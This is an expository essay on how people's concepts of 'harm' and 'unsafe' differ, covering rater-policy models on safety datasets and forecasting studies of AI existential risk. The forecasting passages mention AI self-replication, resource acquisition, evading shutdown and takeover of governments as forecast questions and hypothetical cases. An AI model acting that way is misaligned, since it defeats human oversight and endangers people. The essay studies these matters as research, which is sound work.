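People may also be wrong about their own reasons. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson as evidence that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, and may invent an explanation afterwards. A rater who has just seen 20 violent images might mark a milder one safe by comparison, then say they chose that label because nobody in the image is badly hurt.

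This is a good objection to relying on stated reasons, but a weaker one to asking people about further cases. Lena can judge whether a man who happily loses all his friends has been harmed without knowing why she marked the reply safe. If she says that harm requires injury or distress, but also thinks a thief harms a man by emptying an account the man never checks, she isn't applying the definition she gave. Interviews are therefore most useful for suggesting what a person might mean, which the researcher can then test with cases.

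### Is a penguin more like a chicken or a whale?

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues used similarity judgements to study people's concepts, without asking for reasons or definitions. They gave each of 1,799 Americans one target word, either an animal such as "finch" or a politician such as "Abraham Lincoln". Participants then chose which of two other animals or politicians was more similar to the target. They saw all 36 possible pairs of nine items, each pair twice, and gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, so they weren't just guessing.

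The researchers used a statistical model to sort people who had the same target word into groups with similar answers, without fixing the number of groups beforehand. The model favours a small number of groups but adds one when the answers don't fit the existing groups well enough. Suppose it has sorted nine people into a group of six and a group of three. Before using a tenth person's answers, it gives her a 6 in 10 chance of belonging to the larger group, 3 in 10 for the smaller group and 1 in 10 for a new one. Her answers then change those odds. If they match the usual answers of the larger group on 20 of the 36 pairs and those of the smaller group on 32, she almost certainly belongs in the smaller group. People repeat their own answers about 88 per cent of the time, so we should expect about 32 matches from someone who sees the target in the same way as the group.

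With samples of up to 100 people per word, the model found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The probability that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same group ranged from 14 to 70 per cent for animals and from 13 to 33 per cent for politicians.

To estimate how many groups the samples had missed, the researchers used a formula that ecologists use to count unseen species. If many groups have only one member, a larger sample would probably find more groups. For example, if 100 people fall into ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two, the basic formula adds 0.99 × 4² / (2 × 2), or about four unseen groups. Using a refined version, the researchers estimated that some words had as many as 50 groups in total.

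Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50 per cent, ranging from 33 to 62 per cent across words. They take this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree about a typical comparison. But the figure can't be a simple percentage of matching answers, and is probably a corrected measure of agreement. Even if 90 people split evenly between two options, random pairs would match about 49 per cent of the time, so no word could have averaged 33 per cent. The results for the groups are easier to interpret.

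Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer they did. They usually guessed about two-thirds, whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80 per cent. If the same is true of "harmful", people who write a guideline will tend not to notice that others read it differently, and raters will see no need to explain themselves.

A second experiment used features instead of similarities. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the same animals or politicians, and another 1,000 answered yes-or-no questions built from those lists, such as "Is a finch smart?" The numbers of groups were similar, at 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The researchers acknowledge that people may have disagreed about what "graceful" means rather than about what seals are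 like.

Whether the groups have different *concepts* depends on what we count as a concept. One person may think a penguin is more like a chicken because both are birds, and another may think it is more like a whale because both swim in cold seas. They associate different things with penguins, but they could still identify exactly the same animals as penguins. Conversely, as *Avoiding Conflict* points out, people can give the same answers to comparisons like this without having identical concepts.

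### A similarity test for "harm"

Neither experiment included "harm", but the design would be easy to adapt to it. A researcher could write nine outcomes with the details fixed: a broken wrist, a night of panic, a week of shame, a lost month's pay, a leaked home address, a false belief about vaccines, an unfair rejection for a job, a contented year without seeing friends, and an insult that its target never hears about. For each pair, participants would choose the better example of harm. Nine outcomes again make 36 pairs, or 72 questions if each pair appears twice.

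When asked which of two outcomes is a better example of harm, some people might just choose the worse one, so participants should also say which outcome in each pair is worse. If Lena thinks the year without friends is worse than the week of shame, but the shame is a better example of harm, she isn't just ranking the outcomes by how bad they are.

Developers, evaluators and the public should all answer the same questions, and the model should sort them into groups by their answers, without information about their jobs. If the model puts 70 per cent of developers but only 20 per cent of the public in one group, the two probably differ in what they count as harm. If developers, evaluators and the public are all spread across the groups in the same proportions, people differ about harm, but their role has little to do with it. Comparing only the average answers of developers and the public could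 miss this disagreement within each population, because opposite views can cancel out.

### Measuring the distance between definitions

Similarity tests limit people to cases that the researcher has chosen. In October 2026 Durstewitz and Denis Buehler described a way of comparing definitions that people write for themselves. They asked 125 people to define nine everyday words, including "plant", "jacket" and "game", in 100 to 150 characters. A language model turned each definition into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that acts like a position on a map, with texts of similar meaning close together. The dissimilarity of two definitions is

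δ = (1 − cos θ) / 2

where θ is the angle between their embeddings. It is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. A word's *sharedness* is 1 minus the average dissimilarity across all pairs of people. It ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket".

They also measured *idiosyncrasy*, the share of the variation in these distances that comes from some people's definitions being unusually far from everyone else's:

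idiosyncrasy = 2τ² / (2τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is how much people vary in their typical distance from others, counted twice because every pair contains two people, and σ² is the remaining variation between pairs. Idiosyncrasy was between 0.646 and 0.725 for every word. Durstewitz and Buehler take this as support for individuals having stable meanings of their own. But each person defined each word only once, so the distances could also reflect odd phrasing on the day. Asking the same people to define the words again a month later would show how much of the difference lasts.

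The researchers also tested whether people's definitions predict how they use a word. Participants saw two descriptions, such as a tall oak in a forest and a small orchid in a pot, and chose the one that better matched their idea of a plant. The researchers predicted that each person would choose the description closer to their own definition. These predictions were right 63.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions based on somebody else's definition were right 60.6 per cent of the time, so using a person's own definition added only 2.4 percentage points. On some questions there was little disagreement to predict, and on one, 114 of 115 people chose the same description. Still, a rater's written definition of harm may help very little in predicting which replies she will call harmful.

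The distances also don't show how the definitions differ in meaning. "Harm is whatever leaves a person worse off" and "Harm is whatever leaves a person in pain" have nearly the same wording, but only the first covers painless killing. A developer who writes "adverse user impact" and a nurse who writes "when someone gets hurt" could mean the same thing. To test whether developers and the public define harm differently, researchers could compare the average distance between a developer's definition and a public one with the average distance between two public definitions. Both groups should also define an unrelated word, such as "delay". If developers' definitions of that word are just as distant from the public's, the gap probably comes from writing style.

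### The first words that come to mind

In a companion paper, Durstewitz applies the same measure to word associations, using an existing collection of the first three words that each cue brought to people's minds. He compared people's associations with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, for 25 sensitive concepts in areas including violence and harm, discrimination, and mental health. For 22 of them, the model's associations were closer to a typical person's than two people's were to each other. We should partly expect this from a model that gives average answers, since an average answer tends to be closer to each person's answer than those answers are to each other. The distances between people's answers also varied about 3.4 times as much as those between the model's own.

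Durstewitz suggests using the method to compare people with psychopathy to the wider population on concepts such as harm, or judges to the public on justice. He compared people with a model, so his study doesn't show whether developers and the public differ.

*On the semantic representation of risk* (Wulff and Mata, 2022) is a closer precedent for labels such as "high risk". The researchers asked 1,205 Germans for five words they associated with "risk", then five more for each of those words. The answers formed five clusters, which the researchers named threat, fortune, activity, investment and analysis. Words in the threat cluster, such as "danger" and "loss", made up 37.5 per cent of the direct associations, and those in the fortune cluster, such as "profit" and "fun", made up 30.4 per cent. Older people gave more negative associations than younger people, and women gave more than men.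 In a separate set of English responses, fortune was more common than threat.

A reader who associates "risk" with danger may react differently to the label "high-risk AI system" than one who associates it with profit. But these associations are weak evidence of what people think the label means. Someone can think of money on hearing "risk" and still understand that a high-risk system is one that might hurt somebody.

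### From labels to rules

Oesterling and colleagues try to discover what raters mean without asking them anything new. They build an *Annotator Policy Model* for each rater, a simple set of rules that reproduces her labels as closely as possible. The method has four steps:

1. **List the features that might matter.** GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, read a public set of chatbot exchanges called BeaverTails and listed the words and phrases relevant to safety. After the researchers merged similar entries, such as "bullets" and "gunpowder" into "ammunition", 483 features remained.
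2. **Mark the features in each text.** An embedding model compares the text with each feature and keeps the closest matches, about ten per text.
3. **Fit a rule to each rater's labels.** One version adds up points for the features present. The other looks for combinations, such as "unsafe if the text mentions ammunition and gives instructions". Both treat a text as safe unless its features count against it.
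4. **Compare the rules.** Because every rater's rules draw on the same list, a program can pick out those that one rater has and another lacks.

The paper uses "concepts" to mean the listed features of a text, not what a rater means by "unsafe". The researchers tried to keep these features factual, so that raters who agree that a text mentions a weapon can still disagree about whether that makes it unsafe.

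The two versions represent a difference in threshold in different ways. Suppose Ruth and Piotr both give a reply 2 points if it invites the user back every night and 2 more if it discourages him from seeing friends. Ruth starts from −1 and Piotr from −3, and each marks a reply unsafe if the total is above zero. One feature is therefore enough for Ruth, but Piotr needs both. In the points version, their weights are the same and only their starting scores differ, which shows that Piotr is less strict. In the version with combinations, Ruth's rule is "either feature" and Piotr's is "both features together", so a program comparing their rules would report a difference in content.

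### Testing the rules on model raters

The researchers first tried the method on labels from five language models. Any two models disagreed on about 10 to 20 per cent of the replies. For the part of BeaverTails about drugs and weapons, the fitted rules reproduced between 71 and 83 per cent of each model's labels, although the paper's summary reports accuracy above 80 per cent. On a second dataset, the rules that use combinations identified only 48 to 62 per cent of the replies that the models had marked unsafe. The rules therefore failed to match a model's labels about as often as two models disagreed, or more often, so some of the differences between the models' rules may just come from a poor fit.

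Oesterling and colleagues expect people to disagree even more than the models did, since earlier studies had found less disagreement among models than among people. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) gives another reason to expect this. The researchers had ten small language models simulate many different people, some with an invented age, job and home town, on tasks that included Marti and colleagues' similarity questions. None of the models came close to the variety in people's answers, and models given further training to match preferences generally showed less variety than those without it. Much larger models may do better, but a study that used only model raters could easily miss a minority concept of harm.

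To check that the rules can reveal a known difference, Oesterling and colleagues created two raters from GPT-4o. They instructed "Alice" to treat anything about weapons as safe and "Bob" to treat anything about drugs as safe. The features found only in Alice's rules all concerned drugs, and those found only in Bob's all concerned weapons, so the method recovered both policies from the labels alone.

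This was an easy test because the two raters differed over subjects that appear explicitly in the text. A difference in reasons would be harder to recover. Omar and Lena gave identical labels for different reasons, so the method would give them identical rules.

The researchers also tested whether the rules had found features that influenced the model raters. GPT-4o edited replies to remove the features that made them unsafe according to a rule, for example by replacing a dangerous object with a harmless one, and the rater then labelled the new version. Many labels changed from unsafe to safe, as expected. But some edits only added a disclaimer, and even a changed label wouldn't show why the dangerous object had affected the rater's label.

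### Three patterns in the DICES ratings

The researchers then applied the method to the people who had rated the 350 conversations in DICES. They added features describing what the user and the chatbot do, such as "model: asks a follow-up question". They fitted a set of combination rules to each person's labels and compared it with rules fitted to the safety experts' labels. Three patterns stood out among replies that the experts had marked safe:

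- Some people marked a reply unsafe when the *user* had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had responded safely.
- Some marked it unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some marked it unsafe when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

Oesterling and colleagues divide the causes of disagreement into three types. In operational failure, raters misunderstand the task or do it badly. In policy ambiguity, the instructions leave room for interpretation. In value pluralism, people disagree about what is harmful. The paper classes judging the user as operational failure and the other two patterns as policy ambiguity. Operational failure calls for better rater training, policy ambiguity for clearer instructions, and value pluralism for discussion of whose values should count.

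The rules don't show that these diagnoses are correct. Raters who judge the user instead of the reply are probably making a mistake in many cases, particularly because the researchers appear to have included raters whom DICES had dropped for poor work. But a rater could understand the task and still think that a friendly reply encourages an abusive user. She would mark the same conversations unsafe as someone who had misread the instructions. To find out which explanation is right, a researcher could remind her that only the reply counts and ask her to label it again.

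The other two patterns could also come from beliefs about consequences. Someone who objects to a change of subject may expect the user to take it as agreement, and someone who objects to a follow-up question may expect the conversation to get worse. Alternatively, both may object to the reply itself, whatever it leads to. Telling them what happened next should help to separate these possibilities:

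| Reply marked unsafe | Objection based on consequences | Objection to the reply itself | What to tell the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly answer to an abusive user | It will encourage him | Nobody should be friendly to someone who talks like that | He made no more such remarks |
| A change of subject after a false claim | He will take it as agreement | A chatbot should correct false claims | He did not take it as agreement |
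| A follow-up question about a harmful topic | The conversation will get worse | The chatbot should not discuss the topic at all | The user said goodbye and did nothing harmful |

A rater who then changes her label to "safe" was probably objecting to the consequences. If she keeps the label and believes what the researcher told her, she may have a different concept of "unsafe" or a different view of how chatbots should behave. She may also be judging how likely the reply was to cause harm when the chatbot sent it, so the researcher should tell her what usually follows such replies as well as what followed this one.

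Clearer instructions could hide these differences. If raters were told that changing the subject is always safe, they would agree more, but they might still expect different consequences and have different ideas of what makes a reply unsafe.

The paper's examples of value pluralism have the same problem. The researchers fitted rules to the majority labels of different demographic groups. In one conversation they found this way, a chatbot seemed to recommend tea for a cough. College-educated raters marked it unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less marked it safe. The college-educated raters may put more value on medical caution, or they may expect that someone who drinks tea will put off seeing a doctor. If they expect a delay, evidence about what people with coughs actually do would be more useful than a discussion of values. In another conversation, a user claimed that the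 Earth is flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials were more likely than older raters to call this unsafe, perhaps because they expected the user to go on believing it.

Oesterling and colleagues admit that the line between ambiguity and pluralism is often blurred, and that their models show "which annotators disagree on what, but not why". They suggest collecting explanations and studying whether raters differ in their values, risk assessments or experiences. Their three causes of disagreement don't include a separate category for differences in causal belief or threshold, so anyone using only those three would have to misclassify Omar and Piotr.

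The rules could still save a lot of work. If Ruth's rules and Omar's conflict on 20 of the 350 conversations, a researcher can write outcomes for those 20 and ask both of them to label the replies again. Omar's and Lena's rules would not conflict, so the researcher should also ask about some replies that the raters agree on.

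## Disagreement about AI catastrophe under an agreed definition

Researchers can fix a word's meaning in advance, rather than find out what people mean by it, and see whether people still disagree. This is easier for an AI catastrophe than for a chatbot's reply, because a catastrophe can be defined by how many people survive, which leaves less room for interpretation than "serious harm".

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. For four months, specialists discussed threats to humanity with "superforecasters", who are skilled forecasters without specialist knowledge. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views. The institute started a smaller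 project in spring 2023 to find out why.

### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how they brought together 22 people to forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. They defined this as an event in which at least one of these things happens:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- The world's annual economic output stays below $1 trillion, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years, starting before 2100.
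- The human population stays below one million for at least a million years, starting before 2100.

This definition is much narrower than the everyday meaning of "catastrophe". A plague that killed 95 per cent of people would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10 per cent. Since the organisers chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't show how common such disagreement is.

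For eight weeks, the participants debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

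### From a fixed definition to causal beliefs

The project's definition settled how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe, along with questions such as whether losing touch with a sister is a harm. Participants therefore had no disagreements like Lena's and Piotr's with Ruth about the chatbot's reply. They disagreed about what will happen, as Ruth and Omar do.

The forecasts also help to show where in the chain of events the groups disagreed. Both expected AI to outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with medians of 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned group. If only AI of that kind could cause an existential catastrophe, then

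P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI)

The sceptics' forecasts therefore imply about a 0.13 per cent chance of catastrophe once such AI exists (0.12 / 90), and the concerned group's imply about 23 per cent (20 / 88). These figures are rough because the medians may come from different people, but they suggest that the groups disagreed much more about what powerful AI would do than about whether anyone would build it.

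Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about different routes to extinction by 2100. The median concerned participant gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would cause it intentionally, against 0.02 per cent for the median sceptic, a ratio of 600 to 1. Their forecasts that people would use AI to cause extinction were 0.5 and 0.03 per cent, a ratio of about 17 to 1. "Extinction" means the same thing in both questions, so different understandings of the word can't explain why the gap was much larger when AI acted on its own.

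The participants' reasons fit this explanation. Many sceptics thought that extinction would require a long series of unlikely steps and people would notice the danger and respond. They also expected advanced robotics to take longer to develop than advanced reasoning. Concerned participants thought that an AI pursuing almost any goal might remove people as a threat or use up the resources people need. They pointed out that the arrival of humans had driven many large mammals to extinction.

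### Questions that might narrow the gap

The participants also looked for questions, usually ones that would be answered by 2030, whose answers would change their forecasts. The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade attempts to shut it down.

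Rosenberg and colleagues work through the forecasts of a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe before the answer is known | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that the evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

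A positive finding would widen the gap from 22.7 to about 30.3 percentage points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A negative one would narrow it to about 19.2. The researchers combine the pair's forecasts into a 22.2 per cent chance of a positive finding, so the average gap afterwards would be

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

This is only about one point less than before. By the researchers' own measure, which compares probabilities in a more complicated way, the reduction is about 5 per cent.

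Another question was whether anyone would find a theoretical solution to aligning AI with human values by 2030. The median estimate in both groups was 5 per cent. Such a solution would reduce the median concerned participant's forecast from 25 to 2 per cent, but would not change the median sceptic's at all.

That could be a difference in causal belief or in trust. Experts chosen by the concerned group would decide whether the solution worked, and most sceptics said their forecasts wouldn't change even if leading alignment researchers became much less worried. The sceptics gave less weight to theoretical arguments in general and wanted to see real examples of dangerous behaviour, so people who share a definition of catastrophe can still disagree about what counts as evidence that one is coming.

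Participants on the same side also disagreed about causes. The 22 participants were asked to suppose that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070. Ten raised their forecast of catastrophe, eight lowered it and four left it unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

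These conditional forecasts are fragile. On one question, about AI killing increasing numbers of people in two separate events, the median concerned participant became more worried in ten-minute forecasts but less worried in hour-long ones. Nobody has shown that people can forecast accurately over such long periods. The forecasts are better evidence of why these people disagreed in 2023 than of how likely a catastrophe is.

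A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the Institute's newer panel of AI experts, suggested asking for forecasts conditional on specific interventions to reduce risk. If two experts agreed that a ban on certain models would halve the risk, they would share at least one causal belief, even if their overall forecasts were far apart.

### Wider outcomes and longer periods

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, AI halving the world's population, and AI reducing average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The table gives each group's median forecast.

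| Outcome caused by AI | Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| More than 60% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| Any outcome in the wider set | By 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any outcome in the wider set | 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any outcome in the wider set | 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any outcome in the wider set | Next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

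Widening the outcome reduces the ratio of the concerned group's forecast for 2100 to the sceptics' from about 170 to about five, but increases the difference between them from about 20 percentage points to 27. The smaller ratio shows that the sceptics' original forecast was so low partly because the definition was so strict. Many of them took seriously the possibility of an AI disaster that humanity would survive. But the groups still disagreed substantially about this century, as the difference in percentage points shows.

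Lengthening the period has a clearer effect, reducing the difference to ten points. The concerned group expected any disaster to come before 2100, while the sceptics spread the risk over the next thousand years. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups therefore disagree about how quickly this will happen, and their beliefs about speed are themselves causal beliefs.

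If a gap shrinks when the definition changes, some of it came from the *scope* of the original question, meaning the outcomes and years it covered. People often leave the scope unstated in ordinary arguments. One person may deny that AI is likely to be catastrophic because she is thinking of extinction this century, while another may disagree with her because he is thinking of a halved population by 2500. They could still agree on how likely each outcome is. The dispute over whether "AI safety" covers every harm or only catastrophe is also partly about scope.

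Everyone in the project received the researchers' definitions, so it doesn't show whether sceptics and concerned people would define "an AI catastrophe" differently on their own. To test this, researchers could give the definition to half of each group and ask the other half about "an AI catastrophe" without defining it. If the gap between the groups were 40 points without the definition and 20 with it, about half of the 40-point gap would probably have come from different ideas of what the question covered.

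People can also agree on a label despite very different forecasts. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. If a survey had asked only whether the risk from AI was "high", these sceptics might have given the same answer as the concerned group, even though their forecasts were lower, because their threshold for "high" was also lower.

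### Familiarity with safety concepts

Some experts may be sceptical of AI catastrophe because they don't know the arguments for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, about their beliefs and their familiarity with terms used in AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Only 21 per cent knew this idea well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

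Experts who were more familiar with AI safety terms were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. Much of the correlation could come from the roughly ten respondents who were safety researchers, since they are likely both to know the terms and to be worried. People may also learn the terms because they are already worried.

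Field tried to change participants' beliefs by giving each of them one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology. None had a clear effect. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the Institute's sceptics spent far longer on the subject and hardly changed their views. By the end of that project, each group could summarise the other's main arguments well, though some participants still felt misunderstood. Unfamiliarity may explain why some experts dismiss the risk, but it can't be the main reason those sceptics did.

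Field defined artificial general intelligence for respondents as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, but did not define "catastrophic risks". About 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. They may have thought the risks were exaggerated but still worth attention, or had different risks in mind for each statement. One respondent wrote that the danger came from slow harms to society, such as fake news and inequality, and not from rogue AI.

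Field found two clusters of beliefs, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, and concluded that some disagreements come from different conceptions of AI. But the first cluster includes the statement that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, which most people would read as a prediction. We could ask people who agree with that statement whether they would still call a system "AI" if it had its own goals. If they said yes, their disagreement with the other cluster would be about what people will build, not about what the word means.

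*Why They Disagree* (2025) examines arguments about extinction, jobs and human relationships that leading optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It similarly finds that they disagree mainly about causes and predictions, not morality, but that they also have different conceptions of intelligence and control. Podcast guests don't have to agree on definitions first, so this evidence separates disagreements over meaning from disagreements over predictions less clearly than the Institute's project does.

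None of this shows how experts differ from the public, because superforecasters are not typical members of the public and Field surveyed only experts. A fair comparison would give both groups the same question, with the same definition, time period and answer scale. Otherwise, an expert's forecast of extinction by 2100 might be compared with a layperson's view of "AI risk", which could include losing a job.

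### A check on understanding

Even people who receive the same definition may apply it differently. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a question such as "Will an AI resist being shut down?" may bring different events to mind. A worried person may imagine an AI defying powerful governments, while a sceptic may imagine a trivial case that only technically qualifies. Some participants in the Institute's project did notice the definition's limits, however. One concerned participant moved part of their forecast from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which the definition covers only if it leads to extinction or collapse.

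Summarising an opponent's arguments doesn't test this, but classifying short cases would. Participants could say which of these events, all beginning before 2100, count as an existential catastrophe caused by AI:

1. A virus released by an AI kills 95 per cent of people. Within 500 years, the population and economy have recovered.
2. AI systems take control of every government. Eight billion people live comfortably but have no say in how anyone runs the world.
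3. An AI starts a war that leaves 800,000 survivors. The population stays below one million for the next two million years.
4. A government asks an AI to design a weapon, then uses it to kill everyone.

Only the third clearly counts. The second doesn't, although someone who thinks losing control of the future is the real catastrophe might say it does. The fourth is certainly extinction, but whether AI caused it depends on how the researchers define "cause".

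A randomly chosen half of the participants would classify the cases and learn the right answers before forecasting, and the other half would only read the definition. If the gap between sceptics and concerned people were 20 points among those who only read the definition and 19 among those who classified the cases, misreading the definition would explain very little of the disagreement. If the gap were only 8 points among those who classified the cases, much of the apparent difference in causal beliefs would have come from how people understood the question.

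People could pass this check and still mean different things by "probability". In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be one in six, counting only the known star, one in three, based on the share of stars among the sides we have seen, or four in six, if every unseen side has a star. Lohn calls the first figure Belief, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the last Plausibility, one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

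Suppose a sceptic and a concerned person both assign 0.001 to the evidence for catastrophe, 0.75 to the evidence against it and 0.249 to ignorance. Belief is then 0.001 and Plausibility is 1 − 0.75, or 0.25. If the sceptic reported Belief as her probability and the concerned person reported Plausibility as his, they would seem to disagree by a factor of 250, even though they had assigned the same three values.

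This is possible, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gap in the Institute's project. The superforecasters and several of the concerned participants had forecasting experience, and the two groups gave different reasons for their numbers. Lohn infers from some of those reasons that the groups also had different levels of Belief. He recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome, which would test this directly.

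A definition of "harm" is harder to fix in this way. *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025) notes that tools for assessing AI's effects often assume that their users already share an understanding of harm, and proposes interviews and a survey to examine practitioners' assumptions. Researchers could replace "harm" with something countable, such as how often the widower rings his sister, but that would settle Ruth's dispute with Omar and not her dispute with Lena.

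## What psychiatry and other expert classifications can and cannot show

"Mental disorder" has proved as hard to define as "harm". Psychiatrists and philosophers have argued about it for decades, and clinicians disagree about what causes most disorders. A psychoanalyst may trace a man's crippling anxiety to a childhood conflict, and a neuroscientist may trace it to an overactive alarm system in his brain, yet both will say that he has a disorder. Perhaps developers, evaluators and the public can agree about AI in the same way. The argument has four steps:

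1. Clinicians with rival theories classify clear cases of mental disorder alike.
2. The best explanation is that they share a concept of disorder.
3. People who label AI systems are like clinicians in the respects that matter here.
4. So people with rival theories of AI may also share a concept of "harm" or "unsafe".

The conduct disorder experiments give the first step some support, because most of the students gave the same answer once the text stated a cause. But experienced clinicians agreed less, and those with a psychodynamic approach were more likely than their colleagues to see a disorder. The second and third steps are harder to defend.

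### Harmful dysfunction and the black box

Jerome Wakefield's account of what clinicians share is the harmful dysfunction analysis. Faucher and Forest, in *Defining Mental Disorder* (2021), collected philosophers' criticisms of it together with Wakefield's replies. Fagerberg (2023), in *Medical Disorder Is Not a Black Box Essentialist Concept*, a review of that book, sets out his definition. A condition is a disorder if it meets two requirements:

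- **Harm.** It harms the person or deprives them of a benefit, by the standards of their culture.
- **Dysfunction.** It results from the inability of an internal mechanism to perform its natural function, meaning an effect that helps to explain, through evolution, why the mechanism exists.

On this account, the widower who is in pain six weeks after his wife's death probably has no disorder, because grief seems to be a normal response to losing someone. He would have a disorder if his low mood came from a failure in whatever regulates mood, even if he felt and behaved in much the same way.

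Wakefield uses *black box essentialism* to answer the objection that people talked about disorders long before anyone had heard of natural selection. On this view, people think of a function as anything with the same underlying nature as standard examples such as sight, and they don't have to know what that nature is. Wakefield thinks biologists have since found that it is natural selection. Aristotle could therefore share a concept of function with a modern biologist, and the psychoanalyst and the neuroscientist can agree that something inside the anxious man has failed without agreeing on what it is.

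Faucher's chapter challenges Wakefield to test his claims with experimental philosophy, which studies concepts by asking people to judge cases. Wakefield's analysis implies a testable prediction, that people who learn that a condition involves no dysfunction will tend to stop calling it a disorder. Wakefield adds that a concept never determines a verdict by itself. Two friends can agree on what "bachelor" means and still disagree about whether a man at a party is one, because they noticed different things about him. Ruth and Omar disagree about the chatbot's reply in the same way.

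Fagerberg finds the analysis plausible, but she says Wakefield has several ways to explain away results that don't fit. If people call a condition a disorder when it seems to involve no dysfunction, he can say they must believe it does. "Dysfunction" need only mean, vaguely, that something has gone wrong inside a person. He also declines to specify in advance whose judgements count. He describes the relevant community as the professionals and laypeople who share a certain widespread concept of disorder, which Fagerberg says borders on circular.

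Anyone who defends a shared concept of "unsafe" could make the same mistake. If we count only people who seem to have the concept, we will inevitably find that they share it. If we infer a developer's causal beliefs from her label, we can always invent a belief that makes the label fit. Researchers therefore have to choose the groups beforehand and ask about causal beliefs separately.

Fagerberg's main objection is to how Wakefield uses the idea of a black box concept. Wakefield sometimes writes as though disorder, and not only function, were such a concept. In that case a disorder would be whatever shares the hidden nature of cancer, cardiac arrest and Huntington's disease, and scientists would have to discover what that nature is. That would leave little room for Wakefield's claim that people already mean "harmful dysfunction" by "disorder". She concludes that he has to treat disorder and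 function as different kinds of concept, and that he hasn't explained why they should be.

The same question applies to "unsafe". If people use it to mean "whatever is wrong with the models in the well-known incidents", they could share a concept that none of them can define, and research could show that they were all wrong about it. If they instead mean something they could describe, such as Habli's "unacceptable risk of harm", someone who rejects that description may have a different concept.

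### Typical cases and blurred edges

Lilienfeld and Marino (1995), in *Mental Disorder as a Roschian Concept*, explain clinicians' agreement differently. They draw on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who argued that people apply many words by comparing things with a typical example, not by checking a definition. People agree that schizophrenia and major depression are disorders because most consider them typical examples, but they disagree about marginal cases such as premenstrual dysphoric disorder because such concepts have no exact boundaries and different people's concepts only partly overlap.

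Lilienfeld and Marino also give three reasons to think that evolution can't settle the marginal cases:

- Some recognised disorders affect abilities that evolution probably never selected. People with acalculia have lost the ability to do arithmetic, which is probably a by-product of other abilities.
- Natural selection leaves a wide range of variation, with no natural line at which a fear of snakes becomes excessive.
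- Some symptoms are defences that are working properly, such as vomiting after food poisoning.

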